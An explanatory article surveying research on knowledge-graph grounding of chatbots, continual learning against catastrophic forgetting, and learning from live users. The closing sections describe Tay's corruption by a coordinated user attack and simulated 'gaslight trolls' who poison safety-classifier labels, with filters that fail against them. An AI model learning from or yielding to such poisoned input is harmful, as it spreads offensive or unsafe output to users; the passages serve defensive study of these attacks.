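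Attachment is different from truth, so a reply that mentioned Jake Gyllenhaal instead of the writer would score 0 on this question, even though another triple supports it.

Sheikhi and colleagues first compared the language models with DialogGSR, a specialised system from 2024 built on a much smaller model. On the 759 turns that both tests shared, the 7-billion-weight Qwen scored 85.2 and DialogGSR 55.6, although Qwen had no training on these conversations. DialogGSR is designed to find the relevant triples itself. If it had to do so here while Qwen was given the right ones, part of the gap comes from finding triples rather than writing replies.

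The measure sometimes accepts a reply that mentions the right name without answering the question. The researchers tested this with 20,000 artificial sentences, such as "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database" for the question of who wrote *Game of Thrones*. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that there was no answer in 79% of cases and gave an answer in the other 21%. An earlier measure accepted the name every time. Because the sentences are artificial, 21% is not the error rate on real replies, but some scores are probably too high.

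### Hiding the names

If a model strays from the triples because it recognises Tom Hanks, hiding his name should keep it closer to them. Sheikhi and colleagues used another model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, to list every name in the conversation and its triples and replace each with a label such as "Person1". A language model can do this better than a simple search for names because it can match "RDJ" to Robert Downey Jr. The model that writes the reply is then told only that Person1 starred in a film, which also has a numbered label, and it learned nothing about Person1 in training.

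| Model | Attachment with real names | Attachment with labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion weights | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 83.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 85.2 | 91.2 |

The labels helped every model, but they hardly helped the smallest ones. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, because a reply that shortens "David Ayer" to "Ayer" loses a third of the point, while a label has only one form.

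A more detailed instruction, which told the model not to add anything beyond the triples, helped the two larger DeepSeek models about half as much as the labels did. With the real names still in place, it raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score from 84.8 to 87.0. It raised the 7-billion version's score by three points, more than the labels did.

An automatic scorer rated the replies with labels slightly less natural for most models. When DeepSeek-R1 compared pairs of replies written by its 32-billion-parameter version, it chose the one with labels 37% of the time and the one with names 29%, and rated the rest as ties. No people rated the replies, so it is unclear whether users would notice any difference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines another problem with model judges, which arises when a model grades answers against a reference that contradicts what the model has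 learned.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Replacing the names took 12 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 2.3 hours for writing the replies. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a weaker model needing less compute could replace the names, because a half-anonymised dataset gave in-between scores for the two larger DeepSeek models. But they made that dataset by taking half of its conversations whole from each version. Averaging the two versions' scores would give an in-between result anyway, so this doesn't show how a model performs when some names within a conversation are left unchanged.

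These results all come from OpenDialKG and from open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they may not hold for the much larger commercial models of 2026. The labels also hide mistakes in the graph. If a triple gave *Iron Man* a release date of 1908, a model given the title could detect the error, but a model given only a numbered label for the film would repeat the date.

### When the supplied fact is false

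Whether a model should stick to its source depends on the job. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) sets a strict standard for answering questions. A model should answer when the supplied text contains enough evidence and decline otherwise. A correct answer without evidence counts against the model, because it may have come from memory. This suits a bank's chatbot, whose customers need the bank's own terms. More than half of the replies people wrote for OpenDialKG would fail this standard, but someone chatting about films would hardly object to a true remark from outside the graph.

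A false fact in the source is a harder case. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked the question it answered. There were 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works. In a second version, the model answered the question before it saw the false sentence, and then answered again. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

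| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. The wording of the instruction mattered more than anything else in the study, at least for the three commercial models. These models can disregard a document when instructed to, but they accept it by default.

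The models kept their own answers more often when the facts were well known. Claude switched from its own answer to the false one for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most popular. That makes sense, because a model's memory is more reliable for facts that appeared often in its training data.

The first column exaggerates how easily models give up correct answers. Without any document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%, so in many cases the false sentence replaced an answer that was already wrong. A person who states a fact and then asks about it may also expect the model to accept that fact.

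These results are in tension with Sheikhi and colleagues' finding that models drift from correct triples, perhaps because the tasks differ. Jeripity Venkata's models had to answer one question with one name, which the false sentence supplied. Sheikhi and colleagues' models had to write a whole reply, which left room to add details no one asked about, such as a spouse or another film.

### When the graph has nothing useful

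A search can also return triples that are true but irrelevant. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with about 50 Wikidata triples each. He replaced the right triples with those for an unrelated question, and measured the answers with F1 scores from 0 to 1:

| Triples supplied | Told to use only the supplied facts | Free to use own knowledge as well |
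|---|---|---|
| For this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The fair comparisons are mostly within a column, because the two instructions also led to different answer formats, which affected the scores. The 0.299 comes from a third instruction, a plain request to answer from knowledge.

When given unrelated triples and the strict instruction, the models mostly declined to answer, as the faithfulness standard requires. When allowed to use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Canedo points out that models couldn't fall back on their own knowledge with a company's private graph, whose facts they have never seen. The models also didn't indicate that they had received the wrong triples, so neither a user nor a developer could tell from the answer that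 the search had failed.

Irrelevant triples did little harm as long as the right ones were present. When Canedo kept the triples that led to the answer and replaced all the others with unrelated ones, the score changed by 0.003. This suggests that graph retrieval should prioritize finding the right triples over leaving out the wrong ones.

A strict instruction lowers scores when the graph lacks the answer and the model knows it. The triples contained the full answer to only 16 of Canedo's 43 harder questions. Models restricted to those triples scored 0.270, while models answering from memory without a graph scored 0.427. Canedo first took a comparison of this kind as evidence that graphs harm reasoning over several links, but he retracted that conclusion because he had changed the instruction as well as the graph. Under the same strict instruction, triples helped on questions needing one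 to three links, and the result for four links was unclear.

Another approach prevents drifting. In Pirrò's *The Graph Language* (2026), a language model reads part of the graph, and a classifier then selects a node from that part as the answer. The system can't name anyone outside that part, but it also can't give a correct answer that the graph lacks, and it doesn't write a reply.

Developers may also be able to adjust how much a model relies on the text it is given. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that the choice between supplied and stored knowledge corresponds to a single direction in the numbers a model passes from layer to layer. Shifting those numbers along this direction made the model rely more on the supplied text or more on its stored knowledge, depending on which way they were shifted. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts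 also helped models use retrieved documents and follow rules. However, the shift contains no information about which source is right.

### Facts that go out of date

A graph is often wrong because its facts are out of date. OpenDialKG's facts come from Freebase, which went offline in 2016, so a chatbot that kept strictly to them couldn't recommend a film released since then.

Adding new triples is not enough if the old ones stay. *post-graph-rag* (2026) gives the example of a graph built from a story that records two characters as both allies and enemies, though each was true at a different time. Its system stores when each relation held and can mark an earlier relation as ended when a later document conflicts with it. Wikidata can also attach dates to its facts, but according to *NuggetIndex* (2026), common graph retrieval methods don't pass on to the model whether a fact is still valid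 or whether others contradict it. A model that receives two names for a library's director, without dates, can't tell which one is current.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text persuades models least about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that whether a fact is of this kind predicts resistance better than how popular its subject is. If a fact has changed since training, a model may therefore keep giving its old answer even when the graph has the new one. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of change, and popularity was the better predictor. But most of his questions were about fixed facts, such as who directed a film, and the edit counts covered the whole entry, not just the fact in question.

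## A password-reset bot that learns one task after another

An editor can update an outdated fact in a knowledge graph by replacing one triple, without changing the rest. Updating a model by training it further is riskier, because the model can lose some of its earlier abilities. Lee (2017), in *Toward Continual Learning for Conversational Agents*, tried to prevent this loss in a customer support bot. He believed this was the first use of continual learning in conversation systems.

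Lee, who worked at Microsoft Research, started from the problem that neural chatbots of the time needed thousands of example conversations to learn even simple behaviour. A developer could save effort by taking a bot that already had some of the skills a new task needed and training it on a few conversations about that task, but only if the bot kept its old skills.

### Greetings first, then passwords

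Lee's bot picks its replies from a list by scoring each one against the conversation, much like the chatbot that Young and colleagues connected to ConceptNet. The list can change, so the same network can serve any task.

Lee had three sets of training conversations:

- ten short conversations that he made up, containing only a greeting and a goodbye
- 520 conversations between customers and his company's password-reset system, which support professionals had built from hand-written rules
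- 746 chats in which support staff helped customers with their passwords

He collected all of this in advance, so his bot never learned directly from the people using it. Where the password system had made a mistake, he put in the right reply and ended the conversation there, since nobody could know how the customer would have answered it.

Customers rarely greeted the password system because they had described their problem elsewhere before reaching it. A bot trained on its conversations therefore learned almost nothing about greetings. Lee held 184 of these conversations out of training as a password test. For a second, mixed test, he added a greeting and a goodbye to each one, lengthening it from about two exchanges to four.

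He then trained a bot on the ten greeting conversations, followed by one to five password examples. With five examples, this bot chose the right reply 62.5% of the time on the password test but only 22.8% on the mixed test. A bot trained from scratch on only the password examples scored 27.9% on the mixed test, so the first bot had lost any advantage from the greeting conversations.

This is catastrophic forgetting, and it affected more than the greetings. About half of the replies in the mixed test are about passwords. A bot that got every greeting wrong but handled the passwords as well as before would have scored about 31%. The bot scored lower, so the unexpected greetings must have made its password replies worse too.

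### Springs on the weights

Lee's remedy builds on *elastic weight consolidation*, a method from DeepMind that Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare it to attaching a spring to each weight, which pulls the weight back towards its old value. The springs are stiffer on the weights that mattered more for the earlier task. In Lee's notation, the model trains on the new task by minimising

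L + c Σ Ω(θ_old − θ)²

Here L is the loss on the new task, θ_old is a weight's value after the earlier task, and θ is its current value. Ω is the weight's importance for the earlier task, c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

Suppose a tiny bot has only two weights, a and b, and both equal 1 after it has learned greetings. Its error on greetings is 10(a − 1)² + 0.1(b − 1)², so a small change in a does a lot of harm, while b can move a long way with little effect. The importance Ω is therefore 10 for a and 0.1 for b. The error on passwords is (a + b − 4)², which is zero for any two weights that add up to 4. With c set to 1, training on passwords gives these results:

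| Training on passwords | a | b | Password error | Greeting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| No penalty | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Same penalty on both weights (Ω = 5.05) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| Penalty weighted by importance | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Without a penalty, training moves both weights equally, because both affect the password error equally, and the bot gets worse at greetings. An equal penalty on both weights protects the greetings but leaves the bot bad at passwords. With the weighted penalty, nearly all the change happens in b, and the bot ends up good at both tasks.

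The squared penalty comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For two tasks, A and B, Bayes' theorem gives

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

log p(B | θ) is the negative of the loss on task B, and log p(B) doesn't depend on the weights. Everything the model learned from task A is in log p(θ | A). Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(θ | A) with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's old value. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, which gives the squared penalty. A narrow curve means that even a small change to the weight is heavily penalised, so its importance is high. They estimate the width from the *Fisher information*, which near a minimum measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes.

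Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With plain training, the network got worse at the first task as it learned the next. An equal penalty on every weight preserved more of its performance on the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, as in the example above. With the weighted penalty, one network learned many shuffles in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence and scored them from 0 to 10, with one point for each game played at human level. Agents with plain training never scored above one point, while agents with the penalty learned several games.

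### Importance measured along the way

Lee found that the Fisher information sometimes missed important weights. The method measures importance only at the end of training, so if the loss is nearly flat around the final weights, all of them look unimportant.

He turned to a method from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, who add up importance over the whole course of training. At every step, each weight earns credit for the drop in loss that its own movement caused, which is roughly the slope of the loss times the distance moved, with the sign reversed. At the end,

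Ω = total credit ÷ (total movement)²

Suppose a weight moves by 0.5 where the slope is −2, which lowers the loss by 1, and then stays where the loss is flat. Its credit is 1 and its importance Ω is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, although importance measured only at the end would be almost zero. Moving the weight back to its starting point would add a penalty of 4 × 0.5² = 1, equal to the original drop in loss. A small constant in the denominator keeps Ω from becoming huge when a weight has barely moved.

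For a bowl-shaped loss, Zenke and colleagues derive a precise relationship between this measure and the curvature that the Fisher information estimates. The loss of a neural network has a more complicated shape, so credit from early in training may describe a region the model has since left. Lee therefore reduces the weight of old measurements by multiplying the running totals of credit and movement by λ, a number between 0 and 1, before adding each new measurement. If λ is 0.9, credit from ten steps earlier counts for 35% of its original value, and credit from 50 steps earlier for about 0.5%.

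### What the bot kept

Lee ran the experiment twice, once starting from the made-up greetings and once from the 746 human support chats. The table shows the share of right replies after five password examples:

| First trained on | Test | From scratch | Plain transfer | Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up greetings | Passwords only | 63.0% | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| Made-up greetings | Mixed | 27.9% | 22.8% | 51.1% |
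| Human support chats | Passwords only | 63.8% | 65.1% | 64.1% |
| Human support chats | Mixed | 27.4% | 57.8% | 73.0% |

On the password test alone, the method did no better than plain transfer, and it did slightly worse after the made-up greetings. It helped only on the mixed test, where it beat plain transfer by 28 points in one experiment and 15 in the other.

The experiment with support chats is the more convincing of the two. Lee took the greetings in the mixed test from the ten conversations he had made up for training, so in the first experiment the bot only had to recognise sentences it had been trained on. In the second, it had learned pleasantries from support staff who used different words.

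However, that experiment shows less forgetting than Lee suggests. He writes that the plain-transfer bot gradually forgets its earlier knowledge as it trains on more password examples, but its score on the mixed test rose from 44.6% with one example to 57.8% with five. The lead of Lee's method over plain transfer grew from 5 points to 15. Plain transfer may have lost some earlier skill, or it may only have been slower to learn to combine greetings and passwords.

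The results also don't show whether Lee's own addition helped. He compared his method with plain transfer but not with the versions by Kirkpatrick and colleagues or Zenke and colleagues, so the benefit could come entirely from having some kind of penalty. His data are private, which makes it hard for anyone else to run the missing comparisons.

Two tasks are also a weak test of continual learning, since a bot in service would have to learn many. The skill the bot kept was mostly greetings and goodbyes, which are easier to choose from a list than to write. Mathur and Singh offered Lee's method as one remedy for agents that lack context and common sense, but his bot got better at greeting password-reset customers and gained no facts or everyday knowledge.

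### Keeping a few old examples

Mi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning for Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, described Lee's setting as a single adaptation on a small dataset. They had a model learn six subjects in turn, including hotels, restaurants and trains, from a public collection of conversations. The model had to turn a list of details into a sentence. Given the restaurant name "La Margherita" and the food type "Italian", it might write that La Margherita serves Italian food.

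Their main remedy was *replay*, which means storing some of the old examples and mixing them into the new training data. They kept only 250 sentences in total, however many subjects the model had learned, so they trimmed the sentences for each old subject when a new one arrived. A sentence was more likely to be stored if the model gave it a high probability and it contained few details. The program skipped sentences that repeated a combination of details already stored.

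The method adds an elastic penalty on changes to the model, proportional to the square root of the ratio of old words to words in the new subject. If the old vocabulary has 1,600 words and the new subject uses 400, the penalty is twice its basic strength, because a subject with a small vocabulary needs less freedom to change the model.

Mi and colleagues counted the details that each sentence left out or wrongly added, as a percentage of those it should have contained. This figure can exceed 100%. They averaged it over the six steps of the sequence:

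| Method | Errors on all subjects so far | Errors on the first subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | 64.5% | 107.3% |
| Replay of random sentences | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Replay of chosen sentences | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Replay of chosen sentences, with the elastic penalty | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Retraining on all the data every time | 4.3% | 3.6% |

Replaying randomly picked sentences produced most of the improvement. Choosing them deliberately helped a little, and the penalty almost halved the remaining errors. On the first subject, the full method did better than retraining on everything.

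The generated sentences show what forgetting looks like to a user. When asked to recommend Downing College, a free attraction on Regent Street, a model with replay but a weaker safeguard repeated "located at", left out that entry was free and inserted a placeholder for a hotel's area. It had begun describing attractions with patterns learned for hotels. The full method produced a correct recommendation.

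Pretraining also reduced forgetting. When Mi and colleagues gave GPT-2 plain further training, it got 28.7% of the details wrong, less than half the smaller network's error rate. Replay with the penalty lowered GPT-2's error rate to 5.3%.

### Thirty-seven subjects in a row

In *Continual Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a much longer sequence of tasks. They combined four public collections of conversations into 37 subjects, such as flights, pizza orders and taxis, and trained GPT-2 on one subject at a time, in five random orders. At test time, they didn't tell the model which subject a conversation belonged to, just as a customer wouldn't tell it.

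Besides replay and the elastic penalty, they tried *adapters*, small networks inserted between the layers of GPT-2. Each subject gets its own adapter, and GPT-2's original weights never change, so training on a new subject can't damage what the model learned earlier. At test time, the program runs the conversation through every adapter and chooses the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one that gives the conversation the highest probability. This picked the right adapter 95.4% of the time.

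The table shows results after all 37 subjects. The model had to recognise what the user wanted, such as booking a flight, and get every detail of the request right:

| Method | Request recognised | Every detail right | Details missing from replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | 4.1% | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 4.0% | 5.2% | 58.2% |
| Replay, 50 examples per subject | 81.1% | 30.3% | 17.7% |
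| Adapters | 90.5% | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| Training on everything at once | 95.5% | 48.9% | 12.6% |

Over a sequence this long, elastic weight consolidation was no better than doing nothing to prevent forgetting. The benchmark used Kirkpatrick and colleagues' version rather than Lee's, but the gap to replay is so large that measuring the weights' importance differently seems unlikely to close it. In Mi and colleagues' test on six subjects, however, the penalty still worked fairly well without replay. Errors rose only from 4.8% to 6.4% when they removed the replayed sentences from training. They had calculated importance from carefully chosen examples, and six subjects leave fewer old weights to protect.

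Replay has to store more examples with each new subject, and 50 per subject aren't enough. In a separate test of recognising requests, accuracy was 57% with 10 examples per subject, 76% with 50 and 86% with 500, close to the 88% the model reached when it kept everything. Keeping 500 per subject means storing 18,500 examples. Adapters need more weights with each new subject, and every message requires one extra run of the model per subject. Adapters also can't share what they learn, which may explain why their replies left out more details than the replay model's did.

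Madotto and colleagues also tested a method that stores no old examples and instead has the model generate its own for earlier subjects. It matched replay for the first 12 subjects, then fell behind as the model had to generate examples for more and more subjects.

Real subjects also differ in how many examples they have. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Exemplar Selection in Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2024), a later attempt to choose better examples for replay, uses the same benchmark and reports a range from a few hundred to more than 36,000 per subject. A fixed number of stored examples therefore covers some subjects much better than others.

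### Writing new facts into a large model

Developers of large language models face the same problem with facts, for example when they put a library's new opening hours directly into the weights.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tried this with 20 invented facts, such as one about a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when it gets colder than −10°C. They taught the facts one after another to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. In one condition, they trained the model on the same sentence in two fixed formats, and in the other, on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

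After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked about the other 19. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model trained on repeated sentences answered 1% of the questions correctly, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. The original model got 91% right when the fact was in its prompt, but under more lenient grading that also accepted answers that stated the fact without applying it.

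How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it was trained on later ones. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on ten more, choosing either repeated sentences or varied examples separately for each part. The model answered 8% to 9% of the questions about the first fact when the later facts used repeated sentences, and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. The style used for the first fact made no clear difference. The researchers caution that repeated sentences also changed the weights more, which may account for part of the gap.

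Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated sentences got every question about a fact wrong. Yet it still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than the original model did, keeping a median of 69% of the increase from training. In about two thirds of the wrong answers to these questions, the model used material from a fact it had learned later. The old fact may still have been in the weights, with the model producing the newer one instead. O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the old fact could be recovered.

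### Combining the remedies

Researchers still use the remedies from Lee's time, but now combine them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, had a language model learn 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence without storing earlier sets. The sets included random pairs of symbols, invented facts, and real questions that the model had got wrong. The tests reused the training questions, so they measured only memory.

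After the last set, a model with plain further training could answer 1.2% of all the questions it had learned. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1%, and a combination of four raised it to 34.9%:

- Before each new set, the previous version of the model writes 300 practice examples, as in the method that broke down after 12 subjects in Madotto and colleagues' test.
- A second loss keeps the model's predictions on the new questions close to those of its previous version.
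- An elastic penalty protects important weights. The researchers tried versions based on both Kirkpatrick and colleagues' measure and Zenke and colleagues'.
- Training changes only a small add-on to each table of weights, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). After each set, the program folds the add-on into the main weights and starts a new one.

The self-written examples and the folded add-ons gave the largest gains, and their combined gain was larger than the sum of their separate gains. Even so, the model lost about two thirds of what it had learned.

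### Changing only a few memory slots

Elastic weight consolidation lets every weight move and makes some harder to move. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, freeze nearly everything instead. They replaced one layer of a model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model uses only a few for each word. When a new fact arrives, their program changes the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact and rarely for other text. The score for a slot is

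share of this batch's lookups × log[ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

The background consists of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. Suppose one slot gets 5% of the lookups for a new fact but appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.05 × log(1001 ÷ 1001) = 0, so it stays frozen. It probably handles something general, such as grammar. Another slot gets 2% of the lookups but appears in only nine background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.09, so the program may change it.

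Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on different general knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the memory slots. The model with memory slots learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

The drawback is that the model needs the memory layer from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and reports similarly little forgetting.

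A low forgetting score means little without a measure of learning, because a model that never changes forgets nothing. In Atmuri and Bhogarajula's *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026), a network with a different learning method forgets much less than a standard model with an elastic penalty, but it also predicts text much less accurately.

### Updating a model from the web

Models forget much less when the new material resembles the old. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after their original training data ended. They tested the models on questions from daily news. Five of the six improved on news from after the cutoff, and five improved on older news. No model's average accuracy across 13 tests of general ability changed by more than one point.

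Öncel and colleagues credit the overlap between web collections. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in a new collection are new, and the rest appeared in earlier ones. Training on the latest collection therefore unintentionally replays much of the old material. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) finds that even a small share of replayed data greatly reduces forgetting.

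Although the averages were stable, the models lost many individual answers they had previously gotten right. The model that gained most on older news, OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the true-or-false questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across all 191 comparisons, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. An update that improves a chatbot's average can therefore still break an answer that users relied on.

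Common sense was the only general ability that clearly declined. The largest loss on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was 6 points, and the losses were concentrated in the two OLMo 2 models, the family that learned the most news. Öncel and colleagues see this as a local trade-off, but it is still a reason not to expect continual learning to supply common sense, since here the models lost some of it while learning new facts.

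### Facts that change and facts that don't

New information can add facts, as news mostly does, or replace them, as a library's new hours do. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, tests eight methods on both kinds of change, using a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. The methods include rewriting the model's instructions, several kinds of further training, and ways of compressing long texts.

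When the model had to learn three unrelated skills in turn, the best method was self-distillation, which keeps the new model's predictions close to those of its previous version. It was the only method that left all three scores at or above where they began. The researchers then used monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed and facts that had not, and tested the model on both. Self-distillation did badly here because it trained the model toward its old answers and the new ones at the same time, and the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1.

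Rewriting the instructions gave the best scores on changed facts, but only 0.24 out of 1, and it made answers about unchanged facts worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, was the only kind of further training that improved answers about changed facts without harming the others. But it made the model worse at predicting share prices from company reports, a task with unreliable rewards. No method was best at everything, and the tests covered only one fairly small model.

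These difficulties are a reason to keep changeable facts out of the model's weights. *DYNA* (2026) stores new information in a knowledge graph and never changes the model. This protects the model's old abilities, but the graph must still handle outdated facts.

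## Learning from live users: Tay, BlenderBot 3 and GPT-4o

Lee's password bot never learned directly from its customers. Users would be a cheaper source of training data than conversations collected in advance, and they bring up the topics they care about, but the developers then have to work out which users to believe.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft expected Tay to get smarter as more people talked to it, and to record conversations so that it could tailor its replies to each user. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets when Microsoft suspended its account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Two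 days after the launch, Microsoft apologised and confirmed that Tay was offline.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames Tay's offensive tweets on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", who exploited a vulnerability in the first 24 hours. The post doesn't identify the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned. Tweets that repeated a user's words required no learning, and the other offensive tweets could have come from retraining, stored conversations or Tay's original training data. The episode is good evidence that some users will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but weak evidence about how learning from them changes a model.

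### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) presents a "self-feeding chatbot" that selects its own training examples from its conversations. The chatbot picks each reply from a list of about 128,000 messages that people had written.

After each message from its partner, a separate network estimates whether the partner is satisfied. It learned to do this from 1,000 examples that people had rated. Reactions such as "umm, what?" make a mistake much easier to spot after the fact than beforehand. The next step depends on the estimate:

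- If the partner seems satisfied, the program stores the partner's message as an example of what a person would say at that point.
- If not, the chatbot apologises and asks, "What should I have said instead?" The program stores the answer, and the chatbot asks for a new topic.

The developers periodically retrain the chatbot on both kinds of example, teaching it to choose the stored messages as replies and to predict how people will answer its question.

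In one conversation, a user asked the chatbot about its last mistake, and it replied that it had a toothpick business. When it asked for a better reply, the user wrote "told me about a recent mistake", which describes a good reply but isn't something the chatbot could say. In a sample of 200 such answers, only 53% were sentences the chatbot could have used word for word.

To test the method, the researchers paid people to chat with the bot and collected 60,000 examples of each kind. They measured how often the chatbot picked the real reply out of 20 candidates:

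| Original training examples, from conversations between people | Without the new examples | With the new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.3% | 39.7% |
| 131,000 | 44.7% | 46.3% |

The method helped most when the chatbot had little other training. In the smaller setting, 20,000 answers to its question helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages, probably because each answer addressed a mistake it had just made. Training the chatbot on its own replies made it worse. Even when the researchers kept only the replies that seemed to satisfy the partner, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

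Paid participants have little reason to sabotage a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with users like Tay's. Imitating the partner also makes sense only when both speakers have the same role. For example, an airline's chatbot that imitated its customers would learn to ask for refunds instead of handling refund requests.

### BlenderBot 3's public demo

In August 2022, Meta put *BlenderBot 3*, a chatbot with up to 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason from a menu, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The paper's title describes an agent that "continually" learns, but according to a footnote, Meta would retrain it in large batches and never during conversations, which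 gave the researchers a chance to check the data first.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had rated about 4.5% of the chatbot's replies, with likes and dislikes almost equal. The researchers classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Paid judges rated 83% of the chatbot's messages as good, but only 66% of the users' messages.

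Users' ratings were a weak guide to quality. The judges approved 90% of the replies that users had liked, but also 83% of those that users had not rated and 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. Some of these disagreements may be honest differences of opinion about what makes a good reply.

### Filtering out trolls

A companion study dealt with users who give false feedback on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated users who label messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on about 200 of those labelled messages. Its error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% when half of them were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

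The best filter against these trolls relies on the fact that they misbehave repeatedly:

1. The program divides the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the others and compares its predictions with the users' labels.
2. It discards all the data from any user who disagrees with the predictions too often.
3. It discards the remaining labels that disagree, and trains the final classifier on the rest.

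This reduced the error rate to 12%. Discarding individual labels without considering who gave them reduced it only to 19%, and perfectly removing the trolls' bad data would have reduced it to 8%.

A gentler version gives each label a score:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust is the probability the classifier gives the user's label, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and a doubtful label has a trust of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, the program keeps the label in the first case and discards it in the second, although its trust is 0.6 in both.

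Ju and colleagues use the term "gaslight trolls" for users who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe. No filter improved on ordinary training against these trolls, and filtering out whole users raised the error rate from 21% to 38%. The filters also cannot distinguish a troll from an honest person with unusual opinions, because both disagree with the classifier.

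### What the feedback improved

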